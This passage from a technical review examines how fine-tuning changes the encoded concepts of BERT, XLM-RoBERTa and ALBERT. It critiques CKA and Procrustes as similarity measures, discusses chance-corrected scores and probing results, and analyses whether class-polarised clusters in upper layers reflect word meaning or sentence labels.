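| rude | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (1, 10) |
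| brisk | (10, −1) | (10, 1) | (1, −10) |
| slow | (10, −1) | (10, −1) | (1, −10) |
| hero | (−10, 1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
| fool | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, 10) |
| triumph | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, −10) |
| flop | (−10, −1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, −10) |

With K = 4, the base model has clusters of 20 words, one of which contains "charming" and "rude". In the regrouped model, the second coordinate now represents praise and criticism, so "charming" is grouped with "brisk", and "rude" with "slow". The stretched model keeps the same four groups, but adjectives and nouns are closer together and the other distance has grown. The last column below adds a third change, a 90-degree rotation of the whole base layer.

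| Measure | Regrouped | Stretched | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that survive | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.14 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Average cosine | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0 |

CKA barely changes in the regrouped model, even though every concept is lost. The first coordinate has 100 times the variance of the second, and CKA uses squared variances, so the first coordinate counts 10,000 times as much. Procrustes distance changes a little more because it doesn't square the variances. In the stretched model, CKA is close to zero even though every word is still in the same group.

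Whether fine-tuning counts as having kept the concepts can also depend on the number of clusters the researcher chooses. With K = 2, clustering would separate adjectives from nouns in the base model, but words about people from words about films in the stretched model, so none of the base model's concepts would survive.

### How far to trust CKA

The stretched case is artificial, but Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that a common type of change has a similar effect. Take a set of vectors X, keep a subset S in place, and move all the others the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the old and new versions approaches

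$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S \rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length in } X} \cdot \sqrt{D},$$

where ρ is the share of vectors in S, and D is the effective number of dimensions over which X varies. The result also covers a single outlier, since only the relative movement matters. For 10,000 vectors with an effective dimension of 100, moving one vector of typical length far enough would reduce CKA to about 0.001.

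One experiment tested how CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, responds to changes in the last layer before the output of a small image classifier. Moving the representations of all the images in one class further away, without crossing the boundaries between classes, lowered CKA to nearly zero. A single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered representations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one image also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much further.

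They then trained the network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they wanted between its layers, while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version whose layers all scored as similar was 85.5% accurate, as was a version whose table of scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree.

Davari and colleagues point out that many applications of CKA may never involve such changes, and they do not conclude that it is useless. But fine-tuning a classifier may well involve one, because training rewards the model for separating the classes. If an upper layer moves positive and negative reviews apart, CKA can fall steeply even if most of the groups within each class stay intact. A low score in that layer shows that the distances have changed, but not necessarily that the concepts have.

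High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing low-variance directions barely changed CKA, even when it made a probe much less accurate. They also found high CKA between the early layers of a trained image network and those of an untrained one with random weights, although their filters were very different.

Procrustes distance is a partial check on CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, cites experiments in which it generally tracked changes in a network's behaviour better than CKA did. But like CKA, it gives more weight to directions with high variance. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the single direction with the most variance cut CKA from 1.0 to 0.27, and Procrustes similarity responded in much the same way. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same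 function, and that high linear CKA implies high Procrustes similarity. So when both measures show little change, the Procrustes result adds limited evidence. Billa found that the two measures agreed on whether change increased towards the output in all 190 runs with standard training.

### Scores that arise by chance

CKA also gives unrelated data a score well above zero when there are few examples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard version tends towards 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of examples. For unrelated noise with n examples and d dimensions, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). Billa used 290 inputs, and BERT has 768 dimensions, so two layers of such noise would score about 0.73. Real layers vary mainly along fewer directions,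 which lowers this chance score, possibly by different amounts in different layers.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling. They pair each example in one model with a random example in the other, compute the score, and repeat this 200 times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the calibrated score is

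$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

The correction weakened some of the evidence for the claim that language and vision models become more alike as they improve. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The chance level of this measure is only about 1% with the 1,024 examples used.

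*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this result. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and Shi and colleagues showed that calibrating such a maximum can remove a real trend. At a fixed layer, the CKA of language models still changed with size in the same direction after calibration. Studies of fine-tuning mostly compare each layer with its own earlier state, so they avoid this problem, but they still need to correct for the number of dimensions.

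Shi and colleagues also explain that the measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because agreement on neighbours is a weaker condition than agreement on distances. If all the distances between words in a layer change but keep the same order, each word keeps its nearest neighbours, but CKA can fall.

### Comparing clusters pair by pair

A newer measure keeps the clusters but drops the threshold and the choice of direction. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, go through pairs of tokens and ask whether both clusterings place the two tokens together to the same degree. If $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ are the degrees to which tokens i and j share their clusters in the two models, the score is

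$$\mathrm{CBA} = 1 - \text{average over all pairs of } |p_{ij} - q_{ij}|.$$

When each token belongs to exactly one cluster, two models' concepts can be compared with the Rand index, the share of token pairs on which the two clusterings agree. They agree on a pair if both put the tokens in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters. Losing one word from a concept lowers the score only slightly. When a concept splits or merges with another, the score is the same whichever model comes first.

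They tested it on nine versions of generative models by measuring how clearly each layer's best match among its neighbours stood out from the other layers. On average, that match scored 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with their measure and 1.3 with linear CKA. They also followed Tulu 3 through its published training stages and found the largest shift between the base model and the first stage of supervised fine-tuning.

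The scores need careful interpretation because any fine-grained clustering puts most pairs of words in different clusters. Two unrelated divisions into 600 equal groups would agree on 99.7% of pairs. In the regrouped example above, where no concept survived, the Rand index is still 0.75. Their clustering method also typically leaves out more than half of the tokens, and their formula treats two tokens that belong to no cluster as fully alike. Part of a high score may therefore come from words that the method could not place in either model.

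## Generic concepts and where they survive

A generic concept is an encoded concept that the base model already had and reflects general language rather than the task. When Durrani and colleagues compared the base models with versions fine-tuned on film reviews, the overlap in concepts was high in the lower layers, fell with depth and disappeared near the output.

### Overlap with the base model

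Even at the embedding layer, only 52% of concepts match in BERT, 46% in XLM-RoBERTa and 38% in ALBERT. Durrani and colleagues conclude that every layer changes substantially, but other measurements cast doubt on this for the lowest layers. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT on three other tasks. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of values. The layers closest to the input had hardly changed. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, trained BERT to tag parts of speech and tracked the average vector of each tag. The movements spanned about 4 units in layer 2 and 25 in layer 12.

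If vectors near the input barely move during fine-tuning, much of the 48% shortfall in overlap at BERT's embedding layer probably comes from the clustering, which can regroup many words after a small shift. An overlap of about half may then be close to the highest this method can give. The drop from about half to almost nothing at the top of the network is more likely to be a real change, since the other measures also find the largest changes there.

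In XLM-RoBERTa, some concepts from the base model's upper layers match concepts in lower layers of the fine-tuned model. Durrani and colleagues think these concepts have shifted downwards, leaving the upper layers for the task. But a concept can occupy several layers, so it can produce such a match without moving. For example, if the months of the year form a cluster in layers 3 to 9 of the base model and fine-tuning breaks it up in layers 6 to 9, the cluster in layer 9 of the base model will still match the one in layer 4 of the fine-tuned model. A concept has moved down only if it appears in a lower layer where it was absent before fine-tuning.

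Durrani and colleagues compared each base model's layers with one another. Their results suggest that concepts often recur across the lower layers but less often across the higher ones, so this repetition may not account for all the apparent movement.

ALBERT keeps far less than the other two models, and only its first two or three layers overlap with the base model. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this is because all its layers share their weights. By the sixth layer, vectors have passed through the altered weights six times, so the differences can build up quickly. This is plausible, but sharing does not directly explain why ALBERT's overlap is already the lowest at the embedding layer, which comes before the shared weights. A proper test would fine-tune two models that differ only in whether their layers share weights.

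### Grammatical and semantic groups

A comparison with human tags shows what kind of groups disappear. Averaged over all layers, 17.6% of BERT's clusters matched a part of speech before fine-tuning on film reviews and 11.2% did afterwards. In XLM-RoBERTa the share fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. The other kinds of tag declined too:

| Model | Semantic tags | Phrase tags | Combinatory (CCG) tags |
|---|---|---|---|
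| BERT | 23.5% → 17.0% | 27.3% → 21.4% | 20.6% → 15.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 22.6% → 18.0% | 22.1% → 19.9% | 17.9% → 15.2% |
| ALBERT | 27.3% → 5.3% | 32.6% → 8.2% | 25.6% → 4.1% |

Semantic tags cover categories such as months and negation, and combinatory tags describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. ALBERT lost at least three quarters of its matches on each of the three kinds of tag, while BERT lost about a quarter.

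The loss behind these averages is uneven across layers. In the final layers of the BERT model for film reviews, under 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech, while the lower and middle layers kept most of their part-of-speech clusters. Durrani and colleagues saw the same pattern after fine-tuning for natural language inference and hate speech detection. They conclude that parts of speech matter for predicting a masked word but are not critical for judging sentiment.

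### A control: training on parts of speech

To check this interpretation, they also fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging. In the base model, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. In the tagging model, the figure reached about 84% and stayed above 80% in the final layers. Whether fine-tuning breaks up grammatical groups therefore depends on the task, and the method can find such groups in the upper layers when they exist.

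Zhou and Srikumar saw a similar change in a two-layer version of BERT. They divided its latent space into non-overlapping regions that each contained words with only one part of speech. This took 3,936 regions before training on tagging and 20 afterwards.

However, the control differs from the sentiment model in how its training data is labeled, as well as in subject. Tagging gives every word its own label, which directly rewards the model for separating words by part of speech, while sentiment training gives one label to a whole sentence. A closer control would be a grammatical task with one label per sentence, such as CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English.

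The tags used for the comparison also came from a BERT-based tagger. A BERT model trained on the same task may repeat the tagger's mistakes, which would raise the match a little. But the tagger is almost 97% accurate, so repeated mistakes cannot explain a rise from 23% to 84%.

So the upper layers can reorganise around parts of speech when training rewards it. The control cannot show whether the sentiment model's upper layers still encode parts of speech in some other form.

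### What probes find after fine-tuning

Probes can test for that information directly, and they often detect it. Merchant and colleagues trained small neural networks to read eight linguistic properties from the base version of BERT and from versions fine-tuned on inference (MNLI), question answering (SQuAD) and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words). The table gives five of the eight properties. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the last three columns show the change after fine-tuning.

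| Property | Base model | Embedding layer only | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 88.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Phrase type | 84.4 | 60.2 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical links | 95.5 | 79.9 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | 79.3 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Relations between entities | 79.5 | 58.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Merchant and colleagues concluded that there was no catastrophic forgetting, and noted that repeated fine-tuning runs already differed by about 0.7 points. But some of the losses look larger when compared with how much context adds to a probe's score. For part of speech, a probe on the embedding layer alone scores 88.5, and context adds only nine points. Fine-tuning on SQuAD removes 1.5 of those points, or about a sixth. For "who did what to whom", it removes about a fifth of the gain from context. Fine-tuning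 on MNLI removes only 2 to 3% of the gain on these tasks.

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested whether linear probes could detect two swapped neighbouring words, two swapped clauses or an out-of-place word. When the probe read the average of all the word vectors, fine-tuning on film reviews lowered its accuracy in layers 7 to 12 of BERT by an average of 3.2 points for swapped words and about 1 point for the other two changes. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, accuracy fell by between 3.6 and 4.9 points. Mosbach and colleagues said it was unclear whether fine-tuning had removed the information or only made it unreadable to a linear probe.

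ALBERT's results in these tests were similar to those of the other models. Its upper layers lost between 1.5 and 2.8 points, and its lower layers lost at most 0.7. Yet in the clustering study, ALBERT kept almost none of its old concepts beyond the third layer. The two experiments used different releases of ALBERT and measured different properties, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning can drastically change how a model groups words while preserving much of the information about them.

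A rise in a probe's score is also hard to interpret. Fine-tuning BERT on CoLA raised the probe's score for detecting swapped words in the upper layers by 4.7 points when it read only the classification token, but by only 1.5 points when it read the average of all positions. Much of the information was probably already present at other positions, and fine-tuning collected it in the classification token. Mosbach and colleagues found that, after the same training, the attention of RoBERTa's classification token spread over more words in the last three layers.

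Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) found larger losses when they probed individual words layer by layer in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks and used linear probes for parts of speech, phrases and semantic tags. BERT's scores held up to layer 9 and then declined, most after sentiment analysis and a question-answering task. After MNLI, the decline began between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet it began around layer 5, and accuracy eventually fell by more than 35% and 70% respectively.

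Despite these losses, the information could still be found in the model as a whole. The same researchers ranked each model's 9,984 vector coordinates, across all 13 layers, by how useful they were for part-of-speech tagging. In RoBERTa, the most useful 5% gave 96.7% accuracy before fine-tuning on film reviews and 95.6% afterwards. With the least useful 5%, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 60.4%. Before fine-tuning, almost any small sample of coordinates was enough to identify parts of speech. Afterwards the information was less widespread, but the best coordinates still had nearly all of it. In BERT, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point even with the least useful coordinates.

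*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) also reports that, across 68 probing tasks, BERT tended to represent linguistic features less precisely after fine-tuning.

### The amount of training

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the fine-tuning datasets. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on full datasets and on small samples of them. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed the accuracy of a linear probe that detects swapped words from layer 12. The probe's accuracy on the base model was 83.2%. In the QQP task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

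| Task | Full size | Full dataset | 7,000 examples | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |

After the model was fine-tuned on all of QQP, the probe was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Fine-tuning on only 7,000 examples avoided most of this drop in accuracy.

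A larger dataset brings both more varied examples and more updates to the weights. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on each sample of the data for as many updates as one pass over the full dataset. For the sample of 7,000 QQP examples, this took about 52 passes. The probe then scored about 73%, almost the same as after one pass over the full dataset. The drop in the probe's score therefore depended mainly on the number of updates and hardly at all on how varied the examples were.

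Comparisons between tasks in the clustering study are harder to interpret because MNLI has almost six times as many training examples as SST-2 and about 20 times as many as the hate-speech data. If MNLI changed a model's clusters more, longer training could be the reason.

Whether fine-tuning on MNLI causes little forgetting depends on what one tests. Merchant and colleagues found that a probe could identify parts of speech almost as well as before fine-tuning, while Mehrafarin and colleagues found a loss of nearly 20 points in detecting swapped words. A word's part of speech is often clear from the word alone, but detecting a swap requires information about the sentence. The two studies also differed in the amount of training and the kind of probe.

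### How a group can vanish while its information stays

An example shows why clusters and probes can give different results. Suppose a layer has three dimensions. The first represents whether a word comes from a good or a bad review, the second whether it concerns the acting or the story, and the third whether it is a noun or a verb. Each of the eight combinations contains ten words. The table gives the values of each coordinate.

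| Model | Good or bad review | Acting or story | Noun or verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ±1 | ±3 | ±5 |
| Fine-tuned | ±10 | ±3 | ±1 |

Ward clustering merges the closest groups first. In the base model, these groups differ only in the kind of review, so with K = 4, each final cluster contains only nouns or only verbs and matches a part of speech. In the fine-tuned model, the closest groups differ only in part of speech, so each of the four final clusters is half nouns and half verbs, and none comes near the 95% threshold for a match.

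The noun–verb direction accounts for 71% of the variance in the base model (25 out of 35) and 0.9% in the fine-tuned one (1 out of 110). A linear probe would still classify every word correctly by checking whether the third coordinate is positive.

With eight clusters, the nouns and verbs would form separate groups again. But a real layer contains many other distinctions that could use up the available clusters.

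So far the example assumes that all nouns have exactly the same third coordinate. If the values scatter around +1 and −1 in a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best probe has an accuracy of

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe is almost always right for s = 0.2, right 84% of the time for s = 1, and right 69% of the time for s = 2. If nouns and verbs have the same average, it can only guess. The four clusters mix nouns and verbs in every one of these cases. The disappearance of a cluster is therefore compatible with anything from full retention to complete loss.

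*Beyond Decodability* (2026) compares ordinary probes, which predict features from a model's vectors, with a method that reconstructs the vectors from known features. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, though those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variance in the vectors. The same was true of the speaker's identity in a model fine-tuned to transcribe speech.

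For example, Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, which rewards the model for grouping all prepositions together, and then looked at 40 categories of preposition meaning. Every category had moved closer to its nearest neighbour. Flat boundaries could still separate all 40 in the data they analysed, but a newly trained probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 83.2%. The probe was a small neural network that could have learned curved boundaries, so the fall is unlikely to be only because the categories became harder to separate linearly. Fine-tuning seems to have rearranged most of the information and lost or blurred some of it.

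In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) fine-tuned BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then removed the 700 of the 768 embedding directions with the least variance. The correlation with human ratings fell only from 84.4 to 82.9 on a scale of 100. The task therefore needs little beyond the remaining 68 directions, and the other 700 could contain grammatical information with little effect on the distances between words.

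Removing the 12 strongest directions raised the base model's score from 54.1 to 69.2 but lowered the fine-tuned model's to 82.1. This suggests that fine-tuning puts information about the task into the directions that dominate the distances. The fine-tuned model still did well without those 12 directions, so Rajaee and Pilehvar's claim that this information is essential is too strong. Removing the 12 strongest directions even lowered RoBERTa's score less than removing the 700 weakest.

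A few directions can also dominate a layer without task-specific training. Li and Subramani found that very few directions explained more than 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Clustering by distance may miss a great deal in such layers.

### Reorganised or lost

Comparing an old probe with a new one is one way to tell whether fine-tuning has removed information or changed its form. A probe trained on the base model will still work on the fine-tuned model if the information has kept the same form. If the form has changed, only a probe trained on the fine-tuned model will work, and if the information is gone, neither will.

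*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) applies this test to BERT, using probes that identify a word's semantic class in context. Most of this information survived fine-tuning on four tasks, including one on film reviews. The top layers changed the most, especially when measured with the probes trained on the base model, so at least part of the change there was in how the information was encoded. New probes did slightly better on the model fine-tuned for a paraphrasing task than on the base model.

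Mosbach and colleagues attached the original output head to BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning and found that the models had become worse at predicting masked words, mainly because of changes in the last layers. The researchers did not train a new head, so the result doesn't show whether the models lost the information needed for the task or encoded it differently.

Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and then on CoLA, and the probe scores returned to the level that CoLA training alone produces. When they fine-tuned on QQP first, further training on a paraphrasing task with 3,600 examples did not restore the ability to detect swapped words. Neither result shows whether the information survived the first round of fine-tuning, because the model may have relearned it from CoLA, and the paraphrasing dataset, a hundredth the size of QQP, may have been too small to restore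 it.

The results also depend on the text used. Merchant and colleagues found that a fine-tuned BERT stays much closer to the base model on Wikipedia sentences than on text from its own task. Durrani and colleagues clustered the task's training data in 2022, but their 2021 part-of-speech probes used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of tagged text. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two results. Training a part-of-speech probe on the film-review vectors used for the clusters would resolve much of this uncertainty, but neither study did so.

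More recent work uses stricter tests. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the fast suppression of a behaviour from a slower drift in the representations. Its models learn an artificial grammar and are then fine-tuned on data that omit some of the rules. A linear probe is trained to identify symbols in sequences that follow the remaining rules, then tested on the same symbols where an omitted rule produced them. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the omitted rules in the same way as the others. A probe trained on the omitted rules could adapt to a change in their representation and so fail to detect it.

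Results can also depend on which positions in the input researchers examine. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, affects information about a text's authorship. Probes on the words of the text gave similar results before and after post-training. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, newly trained probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. The researchers also copied internal vectors from one version of a model into the other. From layer 14 onwards, copying the vectors at positions after the text carried over the change in the model's answers. The 2022 clusters group the vectors of words, so they could miss a similar loss at the position the classifier uses.

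## Concepts tied to one output class

An encoded concept is polarised if at least 95% of its members come from sentences with the same label. Durrani and colleagues call all other encoded concepts neutral. They found only neutral concepts in the base models. After fine-tuning on film reviews or hate speech, polarised concepts appeared in the last layers.

This is their most direct evidence that the upper layers reorganise around the task, although its implications for individual words are less clear.

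### Two ways to count

Durrani and colleagues use "word" both for a vocabulary entry and for a single occurrence, and the two senses can give opposite results for the same cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 20 occurrences of eight words, all from positive reviews:

| Word | Occurrences in the cluster | Also appears in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| film | 5 | yes |
| cast | 4 | yes |
| story | 3 | yes |
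| plot | 2 | yes |
| wonderful | 2 | yes |
| moving | 2 | yes |
| heartwarming | 1 | no |
| exhilarating | 1 | no |

If each vocabulary entry counts once, only two of the eight words qualify, so the cluster scores 25% and is neutral. If each occurrence counts, all 20 occurrences qualify and the cluster is positive.

The first way of counting favours rare words, since a word that occurs only once can appear in only one class. Durrani and colleagues probably used the second, which they state explicitly for comparisons with output classes. With the second method, a positive concept can be full of words like "film" and "cast", and its polarity describes the reviews the words came from.

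### Which models lean which way

In ALBERT, polarised concepts appeared from layer 3 onwards, about where its overlap with the base model ended. This fits the suggestion that ALBERT's shared weights let changes build up early. Negative concepts dominated the last two layers of the BERT model for film reviews, while ALBERT had more positive concepts than negative ones.

To test whether this imbalance reflected a bias in the models' predictions, Durrani and colleagues ran all three on about 37,000 random sentences. BERT labelled 69.5% of them negative, XLM-RoBERTa 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%. They found that these shares correlated weakly with the number of negative concepts, but saw no clear evidence of a link. Three models are too few to establish a link, and ALBERT still labelled nearly two thirds of the sentences negative despite having more positive concepts. The number of concepts is also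 a poor guide to how many words each class covers, since one large cluster can contain more words than ten small ones.

A later study gives a stronger reason to doubt the link. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* introduced Latent Concept Attribution, which explains a single prediction in four steps:

1. Cluster the vectors of the training words at each layer, much as in the 2022 study, but include the classification token of every sentence.
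2. For a new sentence, score how much each token's vector contributed to the prediction, and keep the top tokens that together account for half of the total.
3. Use a logistic regression classifier to assign each of these vectors to a cluster.
4. Ask ChatGPT to describe what the sentence has in common with the members of that cluster.

The researchers checked the clusters on a different collection of film reviews, with K = 400. They labelled a cluster negative or positive if about 90% or more of its members came from sentences of that class. The table gives the number of negative and positive clusters in three fine-tuned models.

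| Layer | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 / 1 | 45 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| 6 | 57 / 0 | 45 / 1 | 59 / 1 |
| 8 | 49 / 0 | 116 / 25 | 71 / 0 |
| 9 | 66 / 4 | 226 / 126 | 82 / 7 |
| 10 | 125 / 31 | 235 / 140 | 257 / 92 |
| 11 | 174 / 49 | 258 / 120 | 256 / 110 |
| 12 | 230 / 81 | 254 / 126 | 105 / 270 |

XLM-RoBERTa has more than twice as many negative clusters as positive ones in layer 11, and the reverse in layer 12. Both layers contribute to the same predictions, so the balance in any one layer does not reliably indicate the model's bias.

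The results support the main finding of the 2022 study, since class-based clusters become common only in the upper layers. By the last layer they make up 78% of the clusters in BERT, 95% in RoBERTa and 94% in XLM-RoBERTa. But about 50 negative clusters already exist at layer 0, where a vector contains no information about neighbouring words. These clusters can only reflect which words occur in negative reviews. A count of polarised concepts in an upper layer should therefore be compared with the count at layer 0 as well as with zero.

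### Could chance produce polarised concepts?

Some clusters will come almost entirely from one class by luck. Suppose a share p of all word occurrences comes from positive sentences, and a cluster contains n occurrences drawn independently. The probability that at least 95% of them come from the same class is

$$P = \sum_{k \ge 0.95n} \binom{n}{k}\left[p^k(1-p)^{n-k} + (1-p)^k p^{n-k}\right].$$

With p = 0.56 and n = 6, all six must agree, because five out of six is only 83%. The probability is 0.56⁶ + 0.44⁶, or 3.8%. If all 600 clusters in a layer were this small, about 23 would be polarised by chance. With n = 20, one exception is allowed and the probability drops to 0.016%, so fewer than one layer in ten would contain even one such cluster. The exact balance of labels makes little difference to this conclusion:

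| Cluster | p = 0.56 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 independent occurrences | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 20 independent occurrences | 0.016% | 0.004% |
| 20 occurrences, four from each of five sentences | 7.2% | 6.3% |

The 20 words in the last row come from five sentences. All the words in a sentence share its label, so the 20 words amount to only five independent draws. One sentence from the other class would lower the cluster's purity to 80%, so all five must have the same label. The probability of that is 0.56⁵ + 0.44⁵, more than 400 times the probability for 20 independent occurrences. This dependence is a bigger problem in SST-2 because its training set includes many phrases cut from longer sentences, so the same text can appear several times, often with the same label.

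Occurrences of words with similar meanings also depend on one another. "Dull", "tedious" and "lifeless" mostly appear in negative reviews, so a model that groups them by meaning will produce a cluster that comes mostly from negative reviews, even without any training on sentiment.

Durrani and colleagues ran the same sentences, with the same labels, through the base and fine-tuned models, and found no polarised concepts in the base model. If repeated phrases or negative adjectives were enough to produce many such concepts, some should have appeared there too.

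However, the control does not account for changes in how each cluster's words are spread across sentences. If fine-tuning makes the representations of words in the same sentence more similar, more of those words will fall in the same cluster, and more clusters will be polarised by chance in the fine-tuned model only. A direct test would keep the fine-tuned model's clusters, shuffle the labels among the sentences, and count how many clusters still reach 95%. Durrani and colleagues do not report such a test. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for layers in which most clusters are polarised, unless those clusters are very small or their words come from very few sentences.

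*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* also clustered the final-token vectors of Llama-2-7b-chat, which was prompted to classify reviews without being fine-tuned. At layer 0, 399 of the 400 clusters counted as class-based. But if every prompt ends with the same token, all the vectors at layer 0 are identical, so the clustering probably produced one huge mixed cluster and 399 clusters with a single member each. A cluster with one member automatically counts as class-based. The 2022 study's rule that a concept needs more than five different words excludes such clusters.

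### The missing concepts in MNLI

Durrani and colleagues found no polarised concepts after fine-tuning on MNLI. They suggest that single words are strong clues to sentiment and hate speech, while inference depends on relations between the two sentences. They also suggest that the relevant concepts may be phrases, which a method based on single words would miss.

This is a reasonable explanation of why the words lack a class of their own. "Shop" does not indicate a contradiction the way "dreadful" indicates a bad review. But a word's vector also contains information from the rest of the input, which by the upper layers could include the relation between the sentences. Every word in a contradictory pair could then move towards words from other contradictory pairs.

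The later study found this in two of its three models. It applied the 90% rule to the final layer of models fine-tuned on MNLI:

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Class-based clusters, MNLI | Class-based clusters, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.0% | 0% | 78% |
| RoBERTa | 87.7% | 82% | 95% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 84.5% | 58% | 94% |

The task alone cannot explain the 2022 result, because RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa formed class-based clusters on the same task. But the task seems to affect how early these clusters form. By layer 9, RoBERTa had 352 for film reviews and 89 for MNLI.

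*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* suggests that BERT may have failed to capture the task, but this is unconvincing because BERT's accuracy was within a percentage point of XLM-RoBERTa's. A better explanation is that BERT represents the relation between the sentences in directions that contribute little to the distances between vectors. The output head can still use those directions, just as a probe can identify parts of speech from a layer with no part-of-speech clusters.

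XLM-RoBERTa is harder to explain, because it had no polarised MNLI concepts in the 2022 study and many in the later one. The later study used a lower threshold, fewer clusters and a sample of 9,000 sentence pairs. It also clustered the classification tokens. Training directly teaches the model to separate these tokens by class, so some of the class-based clusters may contain almost nothing else. Repeating the later method without these tokens would show how much they affect the result.

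The method of counting words could also have contributed. MNLI's annotators wrote three second sentences for each first sentence, one per label, so the words of the first sentence normally appear in all three classes. If Durrani and colleagues did count vocabulary entries, very few words could belong to just one class, and they would almost inevitably find no polarised concepts.

### The word's meaning or the sentence's label

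A polarised concept can be interpreted in two ways. On the word-meaning reading, fine-tuning teaches the model which words indicate a class, and the model groups them together. On the sentence-label reading, the upper layers spread the model's overall classification of a sentence to all its positions, and words cluster by that classification. A word like "film" would then join a positive concept only because it appeared in a positive review.

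The two readings make different predictions:

| Case | Word-meaning reading | Sentence-label reading |
|---|---|---|
| "film" in good and bad reviews | stays in a neutral concept | splits between positive and negative concepts |
| "wonderful" in "far from wonderful" | stays with words of praise | joins a negative concept |
| words in a good review that the model misjudges | keep their usual groups | join the negative concepts |
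| a task with few telling words, such as MNLI | few or no polarised concepts | polarised concepts can form |

Most of the evidence from the top layers favours the sentence-label reading. In RoBERTa, only 20 of the 400 clusters in the final layer were mixed. Most of the vocabulary of film reviews is fairly neutral, and the researchers kept at most 20 occurrences of each word, so very common words could not dominate the data. The neutral words are therefore unlikely to all fit into the 20 mixed clusters. RoBERTa's MNLI clusters also support this reading, as does the earlier example of "entertainment", which Garg and colleagues found in different groups depending on whether the review was positive or negative.

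The logistic regression classifier in Latent Concept Attribution matched vectors to their clusters perfectly or almost perfectly at layer 0. In the last layer, its accuracy was 68% for BERT, 71% for RoBERTa and 55% for XLM-RoBERTa, yet the vector with the most influence on the prediction was in a cluster of the predicted class over 99% of the time. So the models separate the classes sharply, but the clusters within a class overlap, as one would expect if the algorithm were cutting two large groups, one for each class, into hundreds of somewhat arbitrary pieces. The 99% figure mainly concerns the classification token, though, which usually has the most influence in the last layer.

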